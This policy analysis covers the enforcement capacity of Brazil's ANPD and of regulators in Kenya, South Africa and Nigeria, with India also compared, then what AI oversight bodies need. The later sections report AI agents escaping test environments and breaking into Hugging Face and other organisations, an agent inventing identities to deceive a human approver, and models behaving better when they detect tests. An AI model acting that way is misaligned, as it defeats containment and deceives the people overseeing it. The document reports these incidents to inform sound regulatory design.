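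In 2022 Congress made the agency a separate legal entity with formal control of its own administration. But it was still too small to run its own administrative services, so it kept using the presidency's until the justice ministry took over that support in 2023.

Seconded staff can return to their old jobs, and many do. The agency's staff turnover was 27.6 percent in 2025, which it counted as a success because its target was below 35 percent. Its most recently completed sanction cases took 609 days on average. If turnover stays at 27.6 percent a year, an investigator who opens a case of that length has about a 42 percent chance of leaving before it ends.

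The government tried to fix this in two steps. In 2024 it authorised 213 temporary hires on contracts of up to five years. The agency spent 2025 selecting them and expected the new staff in 2026. In September 2025, President Lula turned the authority into a regulatory agency, the legal form Brazil uses for its energy and telecoms regulators, and Congress confirmed the change in February 2026. Directors' terms went from four to five years, and the law created 200 career posts for data protection specialists, the agency's first permanent staff.

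The new status also gave the agency the power to close establishments, seize goods and call the police if someone obstructs its work, according to Crespo in *ANPD becomes independent regulatory agency*. Crespo, who coordinates a law course in Brazil, welcomes the change but points out that other Brazilian regulators with similar autonomy have been slow, bureaucratic or captured.

The career posts at ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, are still empty. Gullino (2026), in *ANPD confirma banca do seu primeiro concurso, com 50 vagas imediatas*, reports that the first public exam will fill 50 of them, with tests in 2027. Queiroz (2026), in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD*, reports from the agency's own six-year review that it had 412 people in October 2026, up from 50 in 2021, including 188 on loan and 171 on temporary contracts. The temporary contracts will run out by about 2031, so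 the agency has roughly four years after the first exam to fill the other 150 career posts, or it will shrink again.

Pay may make that difficult. In December 2026 the agency opened the post of head of data breach investigations to people from outside the civil service, at about 14,400 reais a month. Queiroz (2026), in *ANPD abre ao mercado comando da área que investiga vazamentos de dados*, compares this salary with a recruitment firm's salary guide and finds it is half the typical pay of a private-sector information security manager. It is close to what a senior analyst earns, although the job covers five units and the whole country. The person who takes it will also see companies' confidential security weaknesses, which again raises the problem of staff later moving to jobs in industry.

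### Child protection arrived before the new staff

On 17 September 2025, the day the authority became a regulatory agency, the government put it in charge of a second statute. The Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent sets rules for online platforms on age checks, parental supervision, video games and advertising to children. The agency has to write the detailed rules, inspect the platforms and explain the law to the public. The statute took effect in March 2026, before the agency had held any exams for permanent posts.

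The agency was already behind on its older work. It published neither of the two regulatory agenda items it had planned to publish in 2025. It finished six of the nine enforcement projects in its two-year plan and moved another, on safeguards for children's data, into the next plan because of the new statute. By October 2026 it had completed or closed two of the 19 items on its 2025–2026 regulatory agenda. The unfinished items include rules on biometric data, AI, and the sharing of personal data between government bodies.

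Besides its funding problems, the agency completed only about 35 percent of the purchases it had planned for 2025, against a target of 80 percent, although some others were close to completion. A small office needs staff who can run tenders and sign contracts before it can spend a larger budget, and in a new agency such staff are as scarce as investigators. When a government adds a new mandate and the money for it in the same year, the work is likely to start late.

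### Brazil's sanctions

The agency issued its first fine in July 2023, against Telekall, a very small telemarketing company that had offered lists of voters' WhatsApp contacts for a local election campaign. The fine was 14,400 reais (about $3,000). TozziniFreire counted eight sanctions in the agency's first decisions and found that Telekall was the only private company among the offenders. The rest were public bodies, which Brazilian law does not allow the agency to fine.

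The sanction cases were slow. The agency finished three in 2023, after an average of 474 days, and six in 2024, after an average of 609. These averages run from the formal charge to the first decision, so they leave out the earlier investigation and any appeal. In 2025 the agency finished none, partly because it had cleared its backlog and had only one case open. This suggests it was bringing too few cases as well as taking too long over them.

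The agency stepped up enforcement in 2026. The law firm BMA counted 24 new sanction cases by the end of July and called the agency's new approach "demanding". Most of the cases came from a check on whether 56 public bodies and companies had named a data protection officer and given people a way to contact that officer. Of these, 27 fixed everything, eight received notices to correct what was missing, and 21 did not respond and now face sanctions. TeleSíntese's *ANPD avalia abrir processos sancionadores contra 21 entidades* (2026) lists Google and the food delivery company iFood among the organisations that still had requirements to meet.

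By October 2026 the agency had opened 36 sanction cases in six years and finished eight. The yearly figures in its annual report add up to nine, probably because the report defines a finished case differently. Queiroz's headline figure, that 78 percent of cases are unfinished, makes the agency look slower than it is, since at least two-thirds of the 36 are less than a year old. A fairer criticism is that 21 of the 36 concern unanswered letters. Such cases are easy to prove and encourage organisations to reply, but they are weak evidence of whether the agency can prove a complicated misuse of data.

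The exercise also shows that an agency can improve compliance without sanctions, as nearly half of the organisations complied after one check, at very little cost. The agency's order against Meta's use of Brazilians' data to train AI was not a fine either. The agency's policy is to start with guidance and punish later, which is sensible when staff are scarce, provided that someone follows up to check whether the guidance worked.

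Brazil's data protection agency imposed its first large penalty in August 2026, when it fined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, 153.7 million reais (roughly $30 million) over children's data. ANPD (2026) lists five violations. Anyone could watch TikTok's feed without an account, so the company collected data on children without asking their age. It also failed to stop children from registering and could not show that its safeguards worked. Brazilian law caps fines at 50 million reais per violation, so the total was about 60 percent of the maximum for five violations.

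The agency also ordered ByteDance to delete the data it had collected unlawfully. The company promised to give users under 16 the strictest privacy settings, which only a parent can relax, and to remove advertising from the version that needs no account. Unlike Nigeria's data protection commission, which gave up its fine when Meta settled, Brazil's agency obtained these promises and kept its fine. ByteDance could still appeal to the agency's board, and the six-year review does not make clear whether it has paid.

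Ávila (2026), in *Como a multa de R$ 14 mil à Telekall escalou*, argues that fines on this scale were predictable from the law and make compliance a financial issue. The TikTok fine was more than ten thousand times as large as the Telekall one. Two fines are a small sample, however, and the TikTok fine still faces an appeal, a test the Telekall fine has not had.

### Kenya, South Africa, Nigeria and India

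Other large developing countries have taken different routes. The table compares their laws and the largest penalties they have sought, alongside Brazil's.

| Country | Law passed | Authority at work | Maximum fine | Largest penalty sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | August 2018 | November 2020 | 2% of Brazilian revenue, up to 50 million reais per violation | 153.7 million reais (ByteDance) |
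| Kenya | November 2019 | November 2020 | 5 million shillings or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower | 5 million shillings (Oppo) |
| South Africa | November 2013 | December 2016, with full powers from July 2021 | 10 million rand | 5 million rand (two government departments) |
| Nigeria | June 2023 | At once, from an existing bureau | 10 million naira or 2% of revenue, whichever is higher | $32.8 million (Meta), later given up |
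| India | August 2023 | Rules for the board issued November 2025 | 2.5 billion rupees | None |

South Africa took longest to move from passing its law to enforcing it. The regulator's first members took office three years after the law passed. Most of the law came into force only in July 2020, and organisations then had another year to comply, so the regulator could not enforce most of the law for more than four years after its members took office.

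Kenya's data protection commissioner took office within a year of the data protection law taking effect and began fining companies two years later. The first was the phone maker Oppo, which had used someone's photograph on Instagram without consent. In September 2023 the commissioner fined a lender whose agents had sent people threatening messages, a nightclub that had posted a customer's picture and a school that had posted pupils' pictures. The three fines totalled about 9.4 million shillings, or roughly $64,000.

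Kenya's cap on fines is proportionally lower for large companies. A company with a turnover of 100 million shillings risks at most 1 million, or 1 percent of its sales, while one with a turnover of 100 billion risks at most 5 million, or 0.005 percent. A fine of that size may lead a nightclub to change its behaviour, but it gives a phone company or a bank little reason to. The commissioner can also order an organisation to compensate the person it harmed, which may matter more to a small claimant than the fine.

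Nigeria started with a regulation that its information technology agency issued in 2019. In 2022, Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson cited the country as an example of failed drafting, because lawyers without specialist knowledge had copied foreign privacy laws into a series of weak bills that never passed. A year later Nigeria passed a statute and turned its existing bureau into a commission, which avoided the usual wait for a new authority. The commission has since pursued Meta and fined domestic firms. In 2024 it fined Fidelity Bank 555.8 million naira, about 0.1 percent of the bank's annual revenue, though the bank denied breaking the law. In 2025 it fined the television company MultiChoice 766 million naira.

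India's Supreme Court recognised a right to privacy in 2017, and Parliament passed a data protection law in 2023. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to meet the main duties, so there is no enforcement record yet. The law's design already raises doubts, because the central government appoints the chair and members of the Data Protection Board for only two years, decides whether to reappoint them, and can exempt any state body from most of the law.

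Complaints, budgets and collected fines are much harder to compare. Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson found that many African authorities do not publicise their enforcement actions and that figures on investigations are inconsistent between countries. Governments could fix this cheaply by requiring each authority to publish the same few figures every year, including how much of each fine it has collected.

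### When the offender is the state

The state usually holds more personal data than any company and also funds the regulator. South Africa's Information Regulator has tested this conflict of interest more openly than most regulators.

In September 2021 hackers broke into the systems of South Africa's justice department. The country's data protection regulator found that the department had let the licences for its antivirus and intrusion detection software lapse the year before. In May 2023 it ordered the department to prove within 31 days that it had renewed them. The department did not, and in July the regulator fined it 5 million rand, about $270,000. The attack had also disrupted the regulator's own computer systems, for which it relied on the department.

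The fine was mainly a public rebuke, because fining a ministry only moves public money between government accounts, and the officials responsible lose nothing. But it showed that the regulator would punish the department it relied on, and the order to renew the licences addressed the actual weakness.

South Africa's regulator lost its next large case against a government department. For years newspapers had printed school-leaving exam results, recently by candidate number instead of name. In late 2024 the regulator ordered the basic education department to stop releasing the results for publication in newspapers, and fined it 5 million rand when it refused. The High Court ruled for the department in December 2025. One defeat is no disgrace, since a regulator that never loses to the government is probably choosing only easy cases. But the regulator had used its authority against a practice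 that many families wanted to keep and that revealed little about anyone.

Brazil's data protection agency cannot fine public bodies, but most of its early sanctions were against them. It sanctioned the health department of the state of Santa Catarina, which, according to TozziniFreire, failed to secure its records and did not properly tell more than 300,000 people about a breach. It has also sanctioned the federal health ministry, and is investigating the city of Feira de Santana, in Bahia, for publishing personal information on more than 600 people with HIV or other conditions.

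A harder case is developing in the state of Paraná, which uses face recognition in its public schools. According to *Paraná pode ser punido pela ANPD em meio à privatização da Celepar* (Queiroz, 2026), Brazil's data protection agency, the ANPD, found five irregularities. The state lacked an adequate legal basis for scanning pupils' faces and could not show that the system was secure or brought any benefit. The agency also accused the state's education department of obstructing the investigation. Paraná is also selling control of the state company that handles its data, so the agency may soon have to deal with a private owner as well.

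Kenya's most important data protection ruling against the state came from the High Court rather than the data commissioner, who had been in office for less than a year. The government had collected the details of tens of millions of people for a national identity card, the Huduma card, and had started issuing it without first doing the privacy risk assessment that the 2019 law required. The Katiba Institute, a campaign group, sued, and in October 2021 the court stopped the rollout until the government had done the assessment. Letting campaign groups sue gives a country another way to enforce the law when its regulator is too new, or too close to the government, to act.

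### Worldcoin in Kenya

Worldcoin tested almost every part of Kenya's data protection system at once. The project belongs to Tools for Humanity, which OpenAI head Sam Altman co-founded. Its staff photograph a person's irises with a metal sphere called the Orb and turn the image into a code that proves the person is a unique human. People who agreed to a scan received cryptocurrency.

The company behind Worldcoin had registered with Kenya's data commissioner as an organisation that handles personal data, and it had been signing up Kenyans since before the official launch. On 30 May 2023 the commissioner told it in writing to stop collecting iris and face scans, but it continued. When Worldcoin launched worldwide on 24 July, crowds queued at a conference centre in Nairobi for tokens worth about $50, a substantial sum for many of them.

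On 2 August the interior ministry suspended the project, and this time the scanning stopped. The police raided a warehouse in Nairobi and seized equipment. The commissioner obtained a court order requiring the company to preserve the data it had collected. By then about 350,000 Kenyans had signed up. In September a parliamentary committee recommended shutting down the project's platforms in Kenya and taking action against the company. The police investigated, but in June 2024 prosecutors closed the case without charges.

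The Katiba Institute and other claimants had meanwhile brought their own case. In May 2025 the High Court ruled that Worldcoin had acted unlawfully because it had not properly assessed the risks and because people who agree to a scan in return for money have not consented freely. The judge ordered the company to delete the biometric data within seven days under the commissioner's supervision and barred it from collecting more without an assessment and valid consent.

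The commissioner identified the problem two months before the ministry acted, a good result for an office less than three years old. But the office had no way to make the company obey. Its maximum fine was about $35,000, the amount the company would have spent on 700 sign-ups at $50 each. The commissioner's earlier registration of the company may have made things worse, since a certificate looks like approval even if the office has checked only the form.

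Richer countries did not act against Worldcoin much faster than Kenya did. Spain's data protection authority ordered the company to stop collecting data in March 2024, seven months after Kenya, and the authority in Bavaria, where the company has its European base, issued its decision in December 2024. Brazil's agency banned payments for iris scans in January 2025. The main difference is that Spain's order took effect without help from the police, while the Kenyan regulator's letter had no effect until a minister with police officers repeated it.

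### What regulators said about their own work

Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson's study draws on a 2021 roundtable of regulators from 11 African and Latin American countries and on eight interviews with current and former regulators and campaigners. The researchers kept the speakers anonymous, which probably made them franker, but readers therefore cannot check their accounts against the countries' records. Regulators also have an obvious interest in saying they need more money.

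One African authority had about 35 posts in its structure but only about three people on longer contracts. Another started with five members and no staff. Its members had no money for consultants, so they visited Canada, Britain and Germany to learn how to organise themselves, and later built an office of 80. Several regulators set up the registers of data users that their laws required, then found that the paperwork took staff away from enforcement.

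Regulators in one African country said that banks and insurers registered readily, hospitals were starting to, and government bodies lagged behind. A campaigner in another said that the government did not want the authority to pursue the public sector, so the authority had turned to businesses and brought two or three prosecutions in several years. A third authority was still waiting for a health department to delete contact-tracing data after the legal deadline.

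Regulators also had trouble enforcing the law against foreign technology companies. A former Latin American regulator said that Google's usual answer to a case was "Your laws do not apply to me", and that collecting a fine was complicated even after a court had ruled against the company. The fines were often trivial as well. Argentina's law of 2000 set the maximum at 100,000 pesos when a peso was worth a dollar, and two decades of inflation cut that to about $500. A legislature can avoid this by linking fines to turnover or indexing them to inflation.

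Some of the experts blamed the way countries get their laws. An African policy expert described foreigners writing a law, the government passing it to qualify for aid, and nobody then giving the regulator a budget. When a government passes a law mainly to satisfy a donor, its finance ministry has little reason to pay for enforcement.

### Problems that European authorities share

These authorities do have less money than those in rich countries. In 2018 the median African authority had 14 staff and a budget of $500,000, and the median Latin American one had 13 staff and $400,000. Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson compare these figures with a North American median of 647 staff and $58 million, but North America has only a few authorities, in very rich countries. Europe is a better comparison because most developing countries have modelled their laws on its rules.

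European authorities complain of the same shortages. When the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, surveyed its members in 2022, more than three-quarters said they had too little money and even more said they had too few staff. They also struggle to hire engineers. The former Latin American regulator quoted above said that salaries keep technical experts away from data protection authorities in Europe as well, although a small budget makes the problem much worse.

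European regulators also punish few of the organisations that people complain about. France's authority, with about 300 staff, received 17,772 complaints in 2024 and imposed 87 sanctions. The campaign group noyb calculated from official figures that about 1.3 percent of cases before EU authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Brazil's handful of sanctions is small compared with France's 87, but a low ratio of sanctions to complaints is normal.

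Uncollected fines are normal too. By the end of 2025 Ireland's authority, which supervises most of the large American technology companies in Europe, had imposed more than €4 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, because companies do not have to pay while they appeal. Nigeria's long wait for Meta's money is therefore a poor measure of its institutions, and how quickly an authority imposes fines is a better one. Ireland fined TikTok €345 million over children's accounts in September 2023, two years after opening its inquiry. Brazil's agency set out its findings against TikTok in a technical note in 2024 but did not impose the fine until August 2026.

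Brazil now has about two data protection staff per million people, up from 0.25 in 2021 but still below France's more than four. The gap with Europe is no longer as wide as the 2018 medians suggest, at least for a large middle-income country whose government decided to spend the money. But unusually few of Brazil's 412 staff can expect to be there in five years. Until its career posts are filled, Brazil's authority, unlike France's, cannot give a case to someone who will probably see it through the courts.

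## What AI oversight requires that these agencies have not done before

Competition and data protection authorities have already dealt with AI companies under existing laws. The table below lists four cases.

| Case | Legal basis | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's data protection agency and Meta's AI training | Grounds for using personal data, transparency, children's data | Order six days after the new policy began, lifted 59 days later | Training resumed on conditions, without data from under-18s |
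| Ibero-American data protection authorities and ChatGPT | Each country's own privacy law | Began in May 2023, with no announced end | No joint sanction |
| Britain's data protection regulator and eleven AI developers | The UK's version of the GDPR | About two years | Ten made or promised changes; the eleventh is under investigation |
| Britain's competition authority and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI | Merger control | Fifteen months | No power to review the partnership |

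### Brazil's order against Meta

On 26 June 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy in Brazil so that it could train AI on people's public posts. The ANPD opened an inspection on its own initiative, and on 2 July it ordered Meta to stop. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy* lists the penalty for disobeying as 50,000 reais a day. That was about $9,000, which Meta earned worldwide in less than two seconds, so the fine can hardly explain why the company complied. Meta probably cared more about avoiding a public fight with the regulator of a country with 102 million active Facebook users.

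Meta had relied on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* explains why Brazil's data protection agency rejected this. Public posts can reveal someone's religion, politics or sexuality, and Brazilian law allows the use of such data only with consent or for a few listed purposes. People who had posted for family and friends, often long before, could not have expected a company to train AI on their posts. Meta had told its European users about the change by email and app notification, but Brazilians had to find it in the privacy policy and go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form.

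Meta asked the agency to reconsider. The agency refused on 10 July because the company had given no dates for the safeguards it promised. On 30 August it accepted a detailed plan and lifted the order. Meta agreed to notify users at least 30 days in advance, make opting out easier for users and non-users, and replace identifying details with codes before training. The ban on using data from people under 18 stayed in force.

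The agency could move this fast because officials could see the evidence on screen and count the clicks, as in the French case against Google. What happened inside Meta was harder to establish. The decisions did not make clear whether the company had already trained on Brazilians' posts before the order, what would happen to that data, or whether legitimate interests can ever justify AI training. An AI oversight body should still have the agency's power to stop a risky activity within days and argue about the law afterwards.

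### Joint action on ChatGPT

Spain's data protection authority opened a preliminary inquiry into OpenAI on 13 April 2023 (Cañedo and Rodriguez Castro, 2023, *Spain initiates pre-investigative proceedings against OpenAI, owner of ChatGPT*). On 8 May the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, which includes the Spanish authority, adopted coordinated measures on ChatGPT (Digital Policy Alert, *Announced Ibero-American Network coordinated action in investigation into ChatGPT data processing practices*). Sixteen authorities took part, including Colombia's, according to the law firm OlarteMoure's *ChatGPT under inspection*. They planned to examine why OpenAI used personal data, how it secured the data, whether it shared them with third parties, how hard it was for people to exercise their rights, and the lack of age checks.

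A presentation published by SEGIB, the secretariat that serves the region's governments, calls this the network's first joint action on legal compliance. But the network cannot fine a company or give it orders, so each authority still had to act under its own law, and no joint finding or sanction seems to have followed. At the end of March 2023, Italy's authority, acting alone, had ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data. It lifted the order four weeks later, after the company had added an age check and clearer privacy information. Sharing the work saves small authorities from each preparing the same questions, but OpenAI made these changes for an authority that had the power to stop its service.

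### Commitments from ten AI developers in Britain

Britain's data protection regulator began a programme in 2025 to supervise companies that build foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots and other products. It chose eleven companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the British market and their use of higher-risk training data, according to Stan (2026), *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. On 8 October 2026 it announced that ten had made or promised changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI.

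The ICO expects developers to have a lawful basis for training on personal data, explain what they do, let people exercise their rights and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). Most of the examples in Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* concern explanations. Anthropic rewrote its privacy policy for non-users to explain why it uses personal data at each stage of building a model, and Apple promised to describe its filters and safety measures. The regulator had earlier gone further with other products. ICO (2026) reports that its work with Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta stopped some uses of data until the companies could meet their legal obligations.

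The regulator also admitted that current training methods are technically hard to reconcile with data protection law, and it has raised the problem with the government. Jameson's *Mind the gap* explains one reason. Data protection law forbids using sensitive data, such as health records or political opinions, unless one of a short list of conditions applies, and none of them fits model training neatly. A developer that copies large parts of the web is bound to collect some sensitive data. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines would excuse this in some cases, for example if the collection is unintentional and resembles what a search engine does.

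A regulator that applied the law strictly might have to stop most model training, which no government seems to want. Negotiating better explanations was a reasonable alternative. More investigators or larger fines would not have solved the underlying problem, because only legislators can decide which uses of sensitive data to allow.

The eleventh company was Elon Musk's xAI. The regulator paused its supervision of xAI after opening a formal investigation into how its chatbot Grok uses personal data and whether it can produce harmful sexualised images. The investigation was still under way in October 2026.

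### Britain's inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI

In December 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority began to examine whether Microsoft's partnership with the company amounted to a merger. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied most of its computing power.

British law lets the Competition and Markets Authority review a deal when one company gains material influence over another, or moves from material influence to a higher level of control. In March 2025 the authority concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control since then, so there was no new merger to review. It said this did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

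The agency took fifteen months to find that it could not decide the question people cared about. Merger law is written for cases where one company buys another, but AI companies often combine a minority investment with contracts for computing power and rights to use the technology. A legislature could easily close this gap by requiring companies to report such partnerships above a certain value.

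None of the four cases depended on testing a model. The authorities worked from privacy policies, contracts and letters.

### Harms that involve neither personal data nor market power

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks by itself, such as running code, had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

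Britain's data protection regulator has asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about AI agents. Its powers cover only the personal data that the agents might have exposed. If an agent broke into a system that held only software, the regulator would have no case, and neither would a competition authority. The police could investigate, but computer crime laws generally require a person who intended the break-in.

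The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to address the risk that a model will help cause a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological disaster, assist cyberattacks, manipulate people, undermine their fundamental rights or escape human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies can see from such a list what to prepare for, but it may omit a danger that nobody foresaw, so a statute should probably also let the oversight body add to the list.

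An AI oversight body needs staff who know about malicious code and disease-causing organisms, which few people at competition or data protection agencies do. Hiring a biologist to answer an occasional question makes little sense, so the law should let the body borrow specialists from health and security agencies and share confidential company documents with them.

The most useful tool is compulsory incident reporting, because there may be no customer who notices the harm and complains. Data protection offers a good model. Under the GDPR, a company normally has to report a data breach within 72 hours, even if it does not yet have all the facts. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but a fixed number of hours would be easier to enforce.

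### Judging a model before release

Merger authorities decide whether to allow a merger before it happens, but they can do so by reviewing documents. An oversight body that wants to know whether a model will help someone attack a power station has to run the model repeatedly, because it may respond differently each time.

The AI Security Institute's work gives an idea of the effort. It ran one challenge for AI agents 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, 17 by an Anthropic agent and two by an OpenAI agent, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. If an unsanctioned action occurs in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

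1 − (1 − p)^n

The behaviour appeared in ten of 122 runs, or about 8 percent. A regulator that ran the challenge five times would have a 35 percent chance of seeing it, and would need about 35 runs for a 95 percent chance. If the behaviour appeared once in a thousand runs, the regulator would need about 3,000. Somebody also has to read the results, or check the software that reads them, before the regulator can use them as evidence.

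Testing can cause harm too. In the worst case at the institute, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human to approve it. The institute found no real-world harm, but a public body that tests dangerous models needs computers isolated from the internet, people who can stop a test quickly, and a law that settles who is liable if something escapes. Competition and data protection authorities have never needed these protections because the evidence they examine, such as a cartel's emails, does not act on its own.

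The law must also define a failing result. A merger authority asks whether a deal would substantially reduce competition, a standard that courts have refined over decades. The standard in an AI law could be whether a model gives an amateur substantial help in building a weapon, but regulators would need to agree on what counts as substantial help and which tests measure it. Until they do, a company that fails a test can argue in court that the test was wrong.

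### Access to models and company records

Before August 2026, the European Commission relied on companies' voluntary cooperation to examine their models. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had offered access to a new model while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with its Claude Mythos model. Anthropic declined a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson said it would "ensure" access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began. Anthropic did offer access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, Agence Europe reported.

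Under a voluntary arrangement, a company may show more to a body that cannot fine it, and researchers can start without waiting for lawyers. Anthropic publicly thanked Britain's AI Security Institute after the institute reported on Anthropic's agent. But a company that consents to an evaluation can choose which version to hand over, when to do so, and how much time the testers get. Developers with the most to hide can decline, so a voluntary scheme may produce its best evidence about the companies that least need scrutiny.

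Since 2 August the EU has been able to act without AI companies' consent. The AI Office may demand documents, test models, question company employees and order changes to systems that break the law (JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026)). It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers, its closest equivalent to the confessions that competition agencies get from cartel members. In spring the Office had 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety, and Fortune (2026) reported that it was adding 38 people.

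The agent incidents came just before these powers took effect. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* reported on 31 July that both companies had briefed the Commission. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they then handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Office also sent requests to other developers of the most advanced models. It asked about external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

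In early December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The companies could face fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. Opening a formal case more than four months after the incident would be fast for a competition authority, but a company may have replaced the model by then.

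It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the requests as raising the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape from testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this protects both companies. But the Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to address risks from development as well as use, and its research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Neither company meant to test its agents on real targets, so a court could reasonably decide either way. Other legislatures can avoid this problem by stating that a research exemption ends when a test affects someone outside the company.

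The evidence about an escaped agent is in the company's records of what the agent did. A body investigating an escape therefore needs a rule requiring companies to keep these records for a fixed period, the power to demand them quickly, and engineers who can spot gaps in them. Surprise searches, which competition authorities use, would help less, because the records may be on servers abroad and the AI Act's articles on models do not mention searches.

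### Firms with no local office or assets

Courts generally refuse to collect another country's public fines, so a penalty against a company with no local office or bank account may be worth very little. Even Nigeria, where Meta's services are widely used, has struggled to collect from the company.

One remedy is to require the company to appoint a local representative. The AI Act requires developers outside the EU to do this before they put a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative must keep documents and respond to the AI Office, which gives officials a local contact but no money to seize. A law could also require a deposit, though small developers would find this harder to provide than large ones.

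Regulators can also act through local companies that a foreign company depends on. In 2026 Brazil's data protection agency, ANPD, planned to write to app stores because some carry apps whose only purpose is to create or alter intimate images of other people. ANPD relies on a decree that gives the stores duties about criminal content, and it describes its approach as partly cooperative because it wants information from them. The agency may never find the developer of such an app, but the owners of the largest app stores have offices in Brazil and can remove the app for everyone.

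The Chinese developer DeepSeek has responded differently to different regulators. In January 2025 it told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop using Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. In South Korea, new downloads stopped that February and resumed about ten weeks later, after DeepSeek had changed its privacy terms. By October 2026 it was among the ten companies that had made or promised changes for Britain's regulator. A company that wants access to a market may obey the regulator even if it has no assets there, but one that does not care about the market will probably ignore even a large fine.

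Regulators cannot rely on app stores to restrict a model that anyone can download and run on their own computers, such as DeepSeek's. They can supervise only the local organisations that use it, so ordinary inspections of banks and hospitals become more important. Individuals who run the model at home remain largely out of reach.

A regulator needs clear legal power to act through app stores, hosting companies and payment firms, because an order to block a service also cuts off its lawful users. Courts should be able to review such an order within days. The regulator's staff need contacts at foreign agencies more than they need extra lawyers at home, since an agency in the developer's country can question the developer's employees and seize its records.

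### The case for a medicines-style approval body

Data protection authorities that question escaped AI agents about personal data are in a position similar to that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1937. That year, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred Americans. The law did not require drugs to be safe, and the FDA could seize this one only because its maker had called it an "elixir", a word reserved for products that contained alcohol. In 1938 Congress required makers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and in 1962 it also required proof that the drug worked.

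Under prior approval, the company has to produce the evidence, and it earns nothing from the product until the regulator is satisfied. An authority that acts after release has to prove harm while the company keeps selling and uses the income to pay its lawyers. Prior approval would also give AI developers a reason to invest in better safety tests, just as drug companies run large clinical trials mainly because they cannot sell a drug without them. The AI Now Institute, which made the comparison with the FDA, and the British parliamentary committee that wants prior approval for high-risk systems are both trying to shift the burden of proof to companies.

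Approval is expensive for both regulators and companies. The regulator has to employ enough specialists to check every application, including those for harmless products, and companies have to pay for the evidence. The largest developers could afford this more easily than their rivals, so Stigler's concern about licences applies here too. A government can limit the cost by requiring approval only for the few most powerful models and for products with a fixed, risky purpose. The FDA has been able to authorise more than a thousand medical devices that use AI because each has a stated use that a trial can test.

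Delay is a more serious objection for general-purpose models. The FDA's standard review of a new drug takes about ten months. If AI reviews took as long and a developer finished a new model every four months, then by the time the first was approved, the second would have been waiting for six months and the third for two. Meanwhile, the public would be using older models, which may be less safe as well as less capable.

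Competition law offers a better timetable than drug law. The European Commission has 25 working days for its first review of a merger and opens a long investigation only if it has serious doubts. A similar rule for AI would clear most models in about five weeks. It would work only if testers had access to the model before the review began and had enough staff and computing power to run thousands of tests during it.

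The hardest objection to drug-style approval is that AI has no obvious point at which a regulator could block entry to the market. A drug is a fixed substance that reaches patients through factories and pharmacies, but a developer can alter a model after release, customers can connect it to new tools, and nobody has to state what it is for. Developers have also reported models that behave better when they detect a test, whereas a drug works the same way in a trial as it does afterwards.

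A checkpoint at public release would have come too late to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the three other organisations, because they escaped during testing. Drug law requires a company to get permission before first giving a new substance to a human volunteer, years before it applies to sell it. The equivalent for AI would be to require permission to run a powerful agent outside a sealed environment, or an inspection of the environment before testing begins. Either rule would apply inside companies' own laboratories, which the EU's research exemption was written to leave alone.

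## AI oversight bodies in developing countries, and designs that need less

Most developing countries have no AI developers' laboratories to inspect, and few could inspect one, so their AI oversight bodies will mainly supervise the hospitals, lenders and ministries that use models built abroad. Several governments have announced such bodies but have been slow to set them up. In *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, Chowdhury and Das (2026) looked at Bangladesh, Ghana, Rwanda and Indonesia in April and found that none of the planned bodies was working. The table updates their findings.

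| Country | What the government planned | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Seven regulatory bodies | Government still writing the policy in July 2026 |
| Ghana | Responsible AI Office, later a Responsible AI Authority | Office never opened; Authority due by about April 2027 |
| Rwanda | Responsible AI Office | Cabinet approved a National AI Agency instead in June 2026 |
| Indonesia | AI ethics council | Did not exist in April 2026 |

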